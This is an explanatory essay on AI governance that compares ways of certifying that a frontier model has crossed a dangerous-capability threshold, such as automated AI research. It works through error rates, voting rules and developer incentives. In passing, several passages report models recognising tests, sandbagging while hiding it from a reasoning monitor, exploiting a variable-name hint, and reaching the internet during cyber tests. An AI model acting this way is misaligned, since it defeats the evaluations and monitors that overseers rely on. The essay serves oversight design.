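# Who declares that an AI capability threshold has been crossed: two-key, rebuttable and any-party triggers

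## What certifying a capability threshold involves

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability, defined in advance, that brings new duties or limits once a model reaches it. AI companies write these thresholds into their safety policies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first policy in September 2023, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, also has one. The thresholds concern abilities that could do great harm, such as helping to build biological weapons or automating cyberattacks. The duties range from tightening security around a model to halting its development.

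Under the companies' own policies, the developer has the power to declare that a model has crossed a threshold. The alternatives give some or all of that power to regulators and other outside bodies. The choice matters most for the automation of AI research, because a model that can do the work of AI researchers can help build its successor, which may speed up progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives this as one reason to watch AI research first, since acceleration there could make all the other dangers develop very quickly.

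### Definition, evidence, declaration, consequence

Crossing a threshold involves a definition, evidence, a declaration and a consequence, though people often talk about it as one event. The definition describes the level of ability. The evidence is whatever bears on whether a model has that ability, such as test scores, expert trials and records of what the model does inside the company. In the declaration, someone with authority states that the model meets the definition. The consequence is the duty that follows.

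Drink-driving law has the same parts. A legislature sets the blood-alcohol limit, a breathalyser gives a reading, a court convicts, and the driver loses the licence. The reading nearly settles the case, so nobody worries much about which court hears it. Who judges the case would matter a great deal if the readings were vague or contested, which is roughly the situation with AI thresholds.

Different parties can be responsible for different steps. For example, a legislature could define the threshold, the developer could run the tests, and a regulator could declare the threshold crossed. Controlling one step also gives a party some influence over the others. A developer may be able to choose which tests to run even if it cannot block a declaration, and a regulator may interpret a threshold broadly without having the power to rewrite it. The trigger is the rule that determines whose declaration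 makes a threshold count as crossed, and under what conditions.

### Three triggers and how they fail

Three designs would change the present arrangement.

| Design | Who starts | Who can block | What silence means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-key trigger | The developer, by declaring the crossing | The developer, by not declaring; the regulator or verifier, by not confirming | Not crossed |
| Rebuttable trigger | The regulator, by declaring, or the law, by presuming | The developer, but only by disproving the crossing | Crossed, once the regulator has declared or the presumption applies |
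| Any-party trigger | Any one of several named bodies | Nobody | Not crossed, but only if every body stays silent |

The two-key and any-party triggers are both k-of-n rules, under which a threshold is declared crossed when at least k of n bodies say so. The two-key trigger is 2-of-2, and the any-party trigger is 1-of-n. The rebuttable trigger fits this scheme less neatly because its main feature is that the developer has the burden of proving that the model falls short of the threshold.

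All three triggers can go wrong in the same four ways. A false alarm is a declaration that a model has crossed a threshold when it has not. A missed crossing is a real crossing that nobody declares, or that is declared too late for the response to work. Capture means that a certifying body serves an interest it should judge independently. That interest may be commercial, as when an auditor depends on the developer for its income, or political, as when a government wants its leading AI firm to keep going or wants to punish a firm it dislikes. Deadlock is a disagreement or silence that prevents a valid decision by the deadline, so that the default outcome applies.

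Capture and deadlock are institutional failures that do harm mostly by causing mistakes about the model, either false alarms or missed crossings. Which mistake results depends on the trigger's design. Under a two-key trigger, the threshold counts as uncrossed if the keyholders cannot agree, so a real crossing can go undeclared. Under a rebuttable trigger, a false alarm stands if the developer cannot disprove it in time.

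### The thresholds for automated AI research

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026. Its research threshold covers AI systems that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. Energy, robotics, weapons development and AI are the examples. For now Anthropic tests only for AI research, which it considers easier to assess and closer to what current models do well. It will treat the threshold as met if it determines that either of these holds:

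1. Its models could fully substitute for its entire set of research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
2. The pace of AI progress has accelerated dramatically, for reasons that likely relate to the automation of AI research.

The acceleration test requires Anthropic to observe, or expect, a doubling in the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities. Anthropic compares that rate with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity. Finally, the trend must look likely to bring still greater acceleration if it continues.

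"Double" here means fitting two ordinary years of AI progress into one. In the example in Anthropic's footnote, developers in an ordinary year use 3× as much computing power and their algorithms become 3× as efficient, which gives a 9× "effective scale-up". Because progress compounds, doubling the rate gives 9 × 9 = 81× in a year, not 18×. This is a doubling on a logarithmic scale, since log 81 is twice log 9.

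The footnote also separates the pace of progress from the productivity of researchers. A company whose engineers write code twice as fast might find its models improving only a little faster, and it would not have crossed the threshold. Version 3.0, from February 2026, referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, and readers noticed that the phrase could mean either faster progress or more productive researchers. Anthropic (2026) clarified the meaning in version 3.1, five weeks later. Until then, two honest certifiers could have disagreed about the same model, because the threshold could have been crossed much sooner on the productivity reading.

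OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if its impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with those researchers' 2024 baseline. OpenAI must then apply a set of security controls. A model reaches Critical if it can improve itself recursively, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. Either a leading or a lagging indicator is enough. The leading indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The lagging indicator is a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (four weeks, for example), with that pace sustained for several months. At Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

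Anthropic's acceleration test requires a doubled pace of progress, and OpenAI's lagging indicator requires a fivefold one. The baselines differ, but the gap is still large. Anthropic can also act on an acceleration it merely expects, while OpenAI's lagging indicator is met only after several months of actual acceleration. Three months at five times the 2024 pace amount to fifteen months of progress at the 2024 pace, so a developer that waited for that indicator would risk missing the crossing even if it read every number correctly. OpenAI's leading indicator is meant to catch the change earlier, but OpenAI gives no test for when a research agent becomes superhuman.

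The essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticizes the threshold on similar grounds. It objects that a fivefold speed-up is too permissive, that OpenAI never defines a "generational improvement" or "several months", and that the company certifies itself. In the system card for GPT-5.5 (a system card is the safety document a developer publishes with a model), self-improvement was the only tracked category without an external evaluator. The essay proposes halting when an independent body finds that a model's "time horizon" has reached two months. The time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. A two-month time horizon would be far easier to check than "superhuman", but someone would still have to judge whether success on METR's tasks means that a model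 can automate research.

OpenAI may yet replace these definitions. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company would "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment. But the April 2025 version still seems to be in use. When OpenAI's *Path to Astra* declared a model Critical for cybersecurity on 1 September, it linked to the company's 2025 announcement of that version. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, keeps the High and Critical levels. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the card's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has deployed externally that meets High for self-improvement.

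### The starting point: the developer decides

At Anthropic, internal experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. The report covers whether Anthropic believes its models have crossed the thresholds. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and what development or deployment follows. The officer also decides how to interpret the policy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, are told of the decision afterwards. Their approval is needed only when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk other companies' models already pose.

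This arrangement includes some checks. At least 200 employees see the final report without redactions, staff can report breaches anonymously, and crossing the research threshold can bring in an outside reviewer, but only after Anthropic concludes that its model has crossed it. Some of the deadlines also depend on Anthropic's own conclusions. Anthropic promises to publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater misalignment or research-automation risks than the models it has already analysed. The 30 days start when Anthropic makes that determination, so it could take four months to decide without missing the deadline.

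OpenAI gives a larger formal role to an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group. The group receives a Capabilities Report on each covered model and can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper testing. Its findings lead to recommendations, but the company's leadership (the chief executive or a designee) makes the final decisions. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. It can decide without the group's participation, and OpenAI states that the group has no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board may reverse a decision.

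In both companies, the party that bears the burden of a declaration decides whether to make it, though it may decide against its own interest. OpenAI has declared crossings without a regulator's order, and Mowshowitz, often a harsh critic, gave it credit for admitting the self-improvement result "rather than dodging". But a High finding requires only better security, while a Critical finding for self-improvement could stop the company's research, and OpenAI has not yet had to make one. Its willingness to declare High is fairly weak evidence that it would declare Critical.

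### Why the tests do not settle it

Anthropic's handling of Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much judgment goes into declaring whether a model has crossed a threshold. The policy then in force had an earlier, lower research threshold, AI R&D-4, which a model would cross if it could fully automate entry-level AI research. Crossing it would require Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals and explained how the company had reduced them.

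On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced its determination that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. It conceded in the same notice that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Because it did not want to rely on those assessments alone, it published a Sabotage Risk Report on the model, as it had promised to do for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

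Anthropic handled a close call sensibly. It concluded that the threshold had not been crossed, but still did a good part of what crossing it would have required. The weakness is that Anthropic did this voluntarily. Another developer with the same evidence could have announced the same conclusion and done nothing more.

Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the whole scheme. The substitution test in version 3.4 concerns the entire research staff, a much higher bar than the old threshold, which concerned entry-level work. The change may not have been an attempt to avoid the old threshold. Anthropic's stated reason was that one company cannot keep the overall risk low if its competitors don't take similar precautions, and its Risk Reports now discuss misalignment whether or not a model has crossed the research threshold. But Anthropic itself wrote the definition, gathered the evidence, made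 the declaration and set the consequence, and it could revise any of these when the decision became hard.

Better tests would help, but certification would still require judgment. The substitution test is about whether models could replace all of a company's researchers, and nobody will observe that directly because no company is going to stop using its researchers to find out. The acceleration test needs an estimate of how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help. As models contribute more to research, that estimate has to rely on older and older data.

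The evidence also tends to understate what models can do. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. OpenAI regards any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's ability. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of doing so than its predecessor, according to the system card passages that Mowshowitz reproduces. These problems make missed crossings more likely. False alarms can arise when a model does well on tidy test problems but fails at open-ended research.

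The evidence is also harder to trust because AI systems may be doing much of the research and analysis behind the risk assessment by the time a model is near this threshold. Anthropic recommends very high standards of evidence at that point, including careful thought about whether AI systems have manipulated the findings. An outside body that relied on the developer's data would face the same problem and would know less about how the data was produced.

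OpenAI says it decides whether a threshold has been crossed by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, with test scores as one input. Some such judgment is probably unavoidable, but it lets a developer defend either answer in a close case, and the developer has a large financial interest in finding that the threshold has not been crossed.

Anthropic, which does not present its own arrangement as the ideal, writes that the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant frontier developers. These third parties would decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which arguments are adequate. Anthropic adds that one actor's view of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. That difficulty would remain if third parties made the decision.

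## False alarms and missed crossings under different voting rules

Developers, regulators and independent evaluators will all sometimes be wrong about whether a model has crossed a threshold. When several of them judge the same model, the trigger determines which of their mistakes affect the outcome. Requiring them to agree reduces false alarms but leaves more real crossings undeclared. Letting any one of them declare a crossing alone has the opposite effect.

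### Combining imperfect judgments

Suppose, for illustration, that each body detects a real crossing with probability 0.8 and raises a false alarm with probability 0.1 when the model has not crossed the threshold. Suppose also that the bodies err independently, so one body's mistake does not make another body more or less likely to make the same one.

Under a two-key trigger, both bodies have to detect the crossing, which happens with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A false alarm requires both to be wrong, which happens with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If either body can declare alone, a real crossing goes undeclared only when both miss it, with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the detection rate is 0.96. But an error by either body is then enough to cause a false alarm, so the false alarm rate rises to 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19.

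The same reasoning works for any k-of-n rule. If each body declares with probability p, the chance that at least k of n bodies declare is

P = Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), summed from j = k to j = n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j bodies from n. Setting p = 0.8 gives the detection rate, and p = 0.1 gives the false-alarm rate. For two of three, there are three ways for exactly two bodies to declare and one way for all three to do so. Detection is therefore 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³ = 0.896, and the false-alarm rate is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. If any of three can declare, the rates are 0.992 and 0.271.

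A two-of-three rule detects more crossings than a single body and raises fewer false alarms. Each of the two-body rules reduces one of these errors but increases the other.

### What each mistake costs

Choosing between the rules requires some view of how likely a crossing is and how bad each mistake would be. Let π be the probability, before anyone checks, that the model has crossed. Let M be the cost of a missed crossing and A the cost of a false alarm. A rule with detection rate D and false-alarm rate F then has an expected loss of

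L = π × (1 − D) × M + (1 − π) × F × A.

If the prior chance of a crossing is 10% and a missed crossing is R times as bad as a false alarm, the expected loss, measured in false alarms, is 0.036R + 0.009 under both-of-two and 0.004R + 0.171 under either-of-two. These are equal when R = 0.162 / 0.032, or about 5.1, so either-of-two is the better rule when a miss is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm.

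*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares two ways for an organisation to approve projects. In a "hierarchy", a project goes ahead only if two evaluators in a row approve it. In a "polyarchy", approval from either one is enough. With the same evaluators, a polyarchy accepts more good projects and also more bad ones. If the "project" is a declaration that a threshold has been crossed, a hierarchy is a two-key trigger and a polyarchy is an any-party trigger.

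Both systems follow the evaluators when the evaluators agree. They differ only on projects with mixed reviews, so the polyarchy is better if those projects are worth accepting on average. In the threshold example, two bodies split on 32% of real crossings and on 18% of models that have not crossed. If 10% of models have crossed, the bodies will split on 3.2 models that have crossed and 16.2 that have not, out of every 100. About one split in six is a real crossing, so acting on a split is worthwhile only if missing a real crossing is worse than about five false alarms.

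The prior chance of a crossing matters as much as the costs. If it is 1%, the either-of-two rule is better only when a miss is at least 56 times as bad as a false alarm. At 30%, the ratio falls to about 1.3. A rule that makes sense while models are far from a threshold may therefore be too cautious about declaring a crossing once they are near it.

The table gives the expected loss at a 10% prior, measured in false alarms.

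| Rule | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Loss if a miss costs 1 false alarm | 10 false alarms | 50 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of three | 0.512 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 2.44 |
| Both of two | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 1.81 |
| One body alone | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 1.09 |
| Two of three | 0.896 | 0.028 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| Either of two | 0.96 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
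| Any of three | 0.992 | 0.271 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.28 |

Two of three has the lowest loss of these rules whenever a miss is between about 0.6 and 23 times as bad as a false alarm. That range is wide, which is a fairly good reason to find a third competent body before arguing about whether one or two bodies should be enough. Above 23, any of three is best.

*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) proves some general results about how many committee members should have to approve a project. The best number rises as good projects become rarer or the losses from bad ones grow. If members are equally prone to both kinds of error, the best rule moves closer to a simple majority as the committee grows or its members get better at judging. Rules far from a simple majority are mostly useful when the committee is small, its members judge poorly, or one kind of error is far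 worse than the other.

People will disagree about whether that last condition holds for AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which discusses thresholds for requiring audits of AI companies, notes that stakeholders may differ in how many false positives or false negatives they would tolerate. Someone who expects automated AI research to end in a loss of human control would put R in the hundreds or higher, while someone who expects it to bring only faster software would put it lower. R also depends on the consequence attached to the threshold. A false alarm that makes a company tighten its security is a nuisance, but one that halts its research for months could cost it billions. The same model might reasonably face an any-party trigger for tighter security and a stricter rule for a research halt.

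### Repeated checks and shared evidence

The false-alarm rates so far are for a single check, but bodies would check models repeatedly. If three bodies each check once a quarter and any of them can declare a crossing, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.729⁴, or about 72%. The chance is 11% if two of the three must agree, and 4% if there are only two bodies and both must agree.

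Repetition also gives a two-key trigger more chances to catch a real crossing. The chance that it misses the same crossing four quarters in a row is 0.36⁴, or less than 2%. But if the threshold concerns a model that speeds up AI research, a declaration that arrives two or three quarters late may be of little use, because the damage happens during the delay.

All of these figures assume that errors are independent, both between bodies and from one quarter to the next. In practice, every body might rely on the same test results from the developer. If the bodies always made the same mistakes, three would be no better than one, and every rule in the table would have a detection rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1. The yearly chance of a false alarm under the any-of-three rule would then fall from 72% to 34% if each quarter brought fresh evidence, and to 10% if the tests gave the same result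 all year. Repeating the tests also won't catch a crossing that they are unable to detect.

Partial correlation has effects in between. If two bodies each declare with probability p and their declarations have correlation ρ, the chance that both declare is p² + ρp(1 − p). With ρ = 0.5, both-of-two detects 72% of crossings instead of 64%, but its false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 5.5%. Either-of-two detects 88% instead of 96%, and its false-alarm rate falls from 19% to 14.5%. The break-even ratio is still 5.1 because correlation halves the number of splits over both real and false crossings. The better rule is therefore the same as before, but the choice matters less.

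That result requires the correlation to be the same for misses and false alarms, and it may not be. If every body relies on tests that fail to draw out a model's full ability, they will all tend to miss the same crossings, even if their false alarms have unrelated causes. With a correlation of 0.5 for misses and none for false alarms, the break-even ratio roughly doubles, to 10, because a second body that can declare alone adds as many false alarms as it would with fully independent errors but catches only half as many extra crossings.

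Researchers have measured this kind of dependence in panels of AI models that grade other models' answers. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) calculates how many independent judges a panel is worth with the standard formula n / (1 + (n − 1)φ), where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Three judges with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.5 independent ones. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a panel of ten AI judges was worth only about 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agreed. Errors were less correlated between different models (0.24 on average) than between judges that differed only in the random seed of their training (0.36 to 0.39), but neither changing the model family nor changing the prompt eliminated the shared errors.

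A panel's unanimity is much weaker evidence that it is right when its members' errors are correlated. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated panels of 14 advisers who were each right 70% of the time. With independent errors, all 14 would be wrong about once in 20 million cases. With a correlation of 0.2 between the underlying variables that generate the errors, this happened about once in 2,000 cases, and with a correlation of 0.5, about once in 70.

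These correlations come from AI judges and simulated advisers, and may not carry over directly to government bodies. But institutions that all start from the same developer's report have an obvious source of shared error. A body that ran its own tests would probably add more than two bodies that only read the developer's. There may even be a case for fewer bodies, since *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the best single judge did better than the whole panel, because majority voting diluted that judge's signal with redundant votes from weaker judges.

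### Agreeing that a threshold is crossed, or that it is not

The effect of requiring a company and a regulator to agree depends entirely on what they must agree about. Many people like this requirement because it is meant to stop either one from deciding alone, but if both must agree that the model has crossed the threshold, either one can block the response. If they must instead agree that the model has not crossed it, either one can start the response.

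Starting the response unless both bodies clear the model is equivalent to the either-of-two rule, because the response starts whenever at least one body says "crossed". If a model has crossed, the probability that both bodies wrongly clear it is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the detection rate is 0.96, the same as under the either-of-two rule.

More generally, a rule that needs k of n bodies to declare a crossing fails to declare one when at most k − 1 say "crossed", which means at least n − k + 1 say "not crossed". Requiring k bodies to declare is therefore the same as requiring n − k + 1 bodies to clear. With two of three, both numbers are two, so confusing them makes no difference.

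Sah and Stiglitz found the same equivalence for organisations that approve every project unless someone vetoes it. A hierarchy that works by approvals has the same outcomes as a polyarchy that works by vetoes, and vice versa. They add that the arrangements may need different amounts of communication, because a body with a veto has to tell the others which projects it has rejected.

The proof, however, assumes that every body answers yes or no by the deadline. Suppose two bodies review a model, and one says "not crossed" while the other says nothing. If the rule lets either body declare a crossing, nobody has declared one, so the developer carries on. If the rule requires both bodies to clear the model, one clearance is missing, so the response starts. The rules differ only in whether they count silence as "not crossed" or "crossed", so a law that specifies the number of votes must also specify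 how to count silence.

### How judges adapt to the rule

The arithmetic above assumes that each body has the same error rates under every trigger, but real bodies would probably adjust to the rule. Sah and Stiglitz show that evaluators in a polyarchy set a higher bar for approval than evaluators in a hierarchy, because they know that nobody will recheck their approvals and that others have already turned down some of the projects they see. Similarly, a regulator that could declare a crossing alone should ask why the other bodies have stayed silent. (Failing to ask is the root of the unilateralist's curse.) If regulators do ask, the any-party trigger will produce fewer false alarms and somewhat more missed crossings than the table suggests.

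This adjustment can change which system is better. With fixed error rates, a small share of good projects favours the hierarchy. But Sah and Stiglitz give an example in which the polyarchy does better when fewer than half of the projects are good. In that example, the evaluators choose their own bars, and a good project gains as much as a bad one loses.

A two-key trigger creates the opposite temptation, to relax because someone else also has to agree. In the best-known analysis, published in 1998, the political scientist Timothy Feddersen and the economist Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued that requiring unanimous jury verdicts can increase the number of innocent people convicted. Under unanimity, a juror who thinks the defendant is innocent can change the verdict only if all the other jurors vote to convict, so a strategic juror votes as if they had. If eleven other people found the evidence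 persuasive, the defendant is probably guilty, and the juror votes to convict against their own impression. When several jurors reason this way, a unanimous verdict is much weaker evidence of guilt than it seems.

Ten years earlier, Sah and Stiglitz had proved that committee members would vote according to their own evidence under any rule, provided that each is more likely than not to approve a good project and to reject a bad one. Bodies with rates of 0.8 and 0.1 meet this condition. But their proof covers only members who vote with their evidence or against it. The problem arises because Feddersen and Pesendorfer's jurors can also ignore their evidence.

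The effect is modest for two keyholders. Suppose both want the best outcome for society and think a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. A keyholder whose tests came out negative knows that its vote matters only if the other votes "crossed". The evidence is then split, which is enough to justify declaring a crossing when a miss is ten times as bad. In the equilibrium where both use the same strategy, a keyholder with a negative result still votes "crossed" about 11% of the time. This raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 4%, while detection rises only from 64% to about 68%.

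The effect grows with the number of voters. Suppose each juror's evidence is right 70% of the time, guilt and innocence are equally likely, and both mistakes are equally bad. If conviction must be unanimous, a strategic juror with evidence of innocence votes to convict 31% of the time in a jury of three and 65% of the time in a jury of six. The chance of convicting an innocent defendant rises from 14% with three jurors to 19% with six. If the jury of six needed only four votes, it would convict 7% of innocent defendants. Requiring many bodies to all confirm a crossing could therefore give less protection against false alarms than it seems to, although this would require every body to be quite a sophisticated strategist.

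Voting in turn does not solve the problem. According to *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, Dekel and Piccione showed in 2000 that the same predictions hold when jurors vote one after another. This matters for two-key triggers because the developer would normally go first.

*Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting* (2026) argues that unanimity is not generally inferior. Under unanimity, the juror with the strongest evidence of innocence in effect decides the case. This works well in large groups if innocent defendants sometimes produce evidence so strong that one juror should hold out against everyone else. Evidence about AI models may occasionally be this strong. For instance, a verifier might discover that a model scored well because the answers had leaked into its training data. The verifier should then refuse to confirm the crossing,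 however many others have declared it.

*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) offers a different reply. It adds two features of real juries to the model, communication before the vote and the possibility of a mistrial, rather than an automatic acquittal, when jurors cannot agree. With either feature, voting according to one's own evidence is an equilibrium under fairly general conditions, and unanimity then produces fewer mistakes than any other rule.

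Communication helps because jurors no longer have to guess what the others know. The two keyholders in the earlier example think a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. If they compare results before voting and find that they are split, both want to declare a crossing, so both vote "crossed". They therefore confirm a crossing whenever either has a positive result, which gives a detection rate of 0.96 and a false-alarm rate of 0.19, the same as under the either-of-two rule. When the parties want the same thing and can talk honestly, the voting rule hardly matters, because they will reach the decision they both prefer under whichever rule they have.

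Laboratory subjects vote strategically to some extent. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) reports an experiment in which groups of three or six people faced a jury-like problem, each with private information pointing toward the equivalent of guilt or innocence. The experiment varied group size, whether conviction needed a majority or unanimity, and whether people could deliberate before voting. Under unanimity, a large fraction of subjects voted to convict even when their own information indicated innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted. This is fairly good evidence about how individuals vote, but weaker evidence that unanimity produces worse verdicts, because a wrongful conviction still requires every member of the group to vote for it.

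Some of this behaviour may also have a simpler cause than strategy. *Pivotal Voting* (Davenport and Winet, 2022) found that people whose vote could tip a group's decision went against their own beliefs to avoid leaving the group undecided. A regulator that held the last key might feel the same pressure with a deadline approaching and a company waiting, and could be pushed toward either answer, depending on which one would end the matter.

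### When one voter is the regulated company

The theory so far mostly concerns people who want the same outcome and disagree only about the facts. Sah and Stiglitz say explicitly that their committee members share objectives but differ in their judgments. The assumption of shared objectives doesn't hold for a developer that votes on its own model.

In the expected-loss formula, a correct declaration carries no loss, because the response is worth having when the crossing is real. But a developer that has to halt its research loses the same revenue whether the alarm is true or false, while much of the harm from a missed crossing falls on other people. It could therefore do better financially by staying silent, even if it were certain that its model had crossed the threshold. Liability, reputation and its own fear of an accident give it reasons to declare, so the net effect is hard to predict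 when a declaration would stop the company's research.

The developer's detection rate is therefore partly a choice. Suppose it declares only half of the crossings it detects, so its rate falls from 80% to 40%. Under a two-key trigger with an honest regulator, overall detection falls from 64% to 32%. Under either-of-two, it falls only from 96% to 88%. If the developer never declares, the two-key trigger detects nothing, while either-of-two still detects 80%. A two-of-three trigger then needs both outside bodies to declare, so it detects 64%.

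The bodies' judgments are not independent either, because the developer produces much of the evidence that the others use. If it runs weak tests, they all miss the crossing, and a unanimous finding of "not crossed" offers little reassurance. *When Consensus Acquits* makes a related argument about courts. If someone may have captured the judges, an honest court and a captured one look most alike when the vote to convict is unanimous. The best rule then acquits a defendant whom every judge votes to convict. The Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judea, had such a rule.

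Coughlan's remedy, talking before the vote, is also less useful here. It works when each side has a reason to be truthful, but a developer that wants to avoid a halt has a reason to share only its reassuring results, so the regulator should discount what it hears. Talking would help more if the regulator could inspect the raw results.

*Optimally Dictatorial Committees* (2025) studies a situation closer to this one. A committee has to decide whether to enact a policy of unknown benefit. A lobbyist who always wants the policy enacted can give the committee information, and the members can gather more through their own effort. The best voting rule is to let the member who is hardest to convince decide alone. Under any other rule, the committee is less likely to enact a good policy and more likely to enact a bad one, and its members have to put in more effort. If the policy is permission to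 keep developing a model, and the lobbyist is the developer, this is an argument for making the developer persuade the most sceptical competent regulator. But the result depends on the developer having no vote, and a two-key trigger gives it one.

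## Developer declares, regulator verifies

In a two-key trigger, the developer declares first because it has the model, and outsiders may not know the model exists until the company announces it. A regulator, or a verifier acting for one, then checks what the developer reports.

### From finding to consequence

The process starts inside the company, when staff conclude that a model has or may have crossed a threshold. They can reach that conclusion quickly. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes test results from the past few days on a forthcoming model, Astra, which had led the company to a conclusion the night before.

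The developer then notifies the verifier. It should state whether it believes the model has crossed the threshold or only that it cannot rule this out, because the two claims need different checks. A verifier can confirm the weaker claim with much less evidence. A law that recognises only the stronger claim gives an unsure developer a reason not to report.

The next step, access, is probably the hardest. A verifier needs the raw results and usually a version of the model without its safety training, since a model that refuses dangerous questions looks less able than it is. On one 60-question biology test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra scored 63% if its refusals counted as wrong answers and 90% if they counted as right ones. A verifier who saw only the refusals could not tell whether the model was above or below the expert baseline of 80%. Verifiers also need time. Britain's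 AI Security Institute studied whether Astra could evade monitoring but could not finish its tests of the model working as an agent.

Giving outsiders access is also risky. OpenAI has disclosed incidents in which its models, with some safeguards reduced, reached the public internet during cyber tests by the Institute and by Irregular, a security company. The Institute had deliberately turned on internet access, but Irregular had meant its tests to be isolated. A verifier therefore needs secure facilities as well as expertise.

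The verifier then confirms or refuses. A refusal could mean that the model is below the threshold, or only that the evidence doesn't prove it is above. Under a two-key trigger, the threshold counts as uncrossed in both cases, even though the findings differ.

The duties attached to the threshold begin when the regulator confirms the developer's declaration. Until then, the developer may keep training a model that it has itself reported as dangerous, unless the law requires precautions from the day of the declaration. Requiring those precautions seems clearly worthwhile, since the developer usually has the least reason to exaggerate the danger.

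### The argument for a second key

The case for the two-key trigger needs four premises:

1. The developer sees the evidence first.
2. A developer that finds a crossing will report it.
3. The verifier will catch some of the developer's mistakes, because it does not make all the same ones.
4. False alarms cost enough to justify waiting for a second look.

If all four hold, requiring both parties to agree gets the best information to the people deciding and filters out errors before anyone halts a research programme.

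Developers see the evidence first, especially on automated AI research. In one OpenAI test, a model has to debug 41 real problems that arose in the company's research experiments and took experienced researchers hours or days to solve. In another, the model writes low-level code for OpenAI's hardware. A regulator could not have built either test without the company's help. Astra solved 78% of the debugging problems, and OpenAI judged it below the High threshold for self-improvement.

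A second examiner would probably also catch some mistakes that the developer misses. OpenAI found two problems with Astra's test results itself, but it could miss others. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. On one task, though, it failed to exploit the intended flaw and succeeded by recalling a different one, which suggests that the score partly reflects what it had already seen. In a protein-design test, some versions of the model inferred from a variable name containing "single_true" that exactly one of five candidates was correct.

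The two examiners will still share some errors because they are testing the same model, and a model that deliberately underperformed could fool both. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it, a monitor reading the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of the questions it had deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly 100% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

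Whether false alarms are bad enough to justify the wait depends on the threshold. In the earlier two-body example, the wait was justified only when a miss was less than about five times as bad as a false alarm.

The second key filters out false alarms, but a developer that bears the burdens of its own declarations has little reason to raise them. The filter still has some use, because honest mistakes will happen and a company might exaggerate to impress investors or to bring regulation down on its rivals. However, the claim that most needs checking is "our model has not crossed", and a two-key trigger never sends that claim to the verifier.

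### The price of silence

This arrangement still relies on the developer to report what it finds. If the developer reports nothing, a regulator that acts only on declarations has nothing to verify. Outsiders can't tell whether the developer missed the crossing or chose not to report it.

A simple condition describes when a purely self-interested developer would speak up. Let C be what declaring costs it, mostly through delay. Let q be the probability that an inspector examines the model anyway, d the probability that the inspection detects the crossing, and F the penalty for having hidden it. Declaring pays only if

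q × d × F ≥ C.

In the simplest two-key design, nobody inspects without a declaration, so q is zero. The left side is then also zero, and no penalty is large enough to satisfy the inequality.

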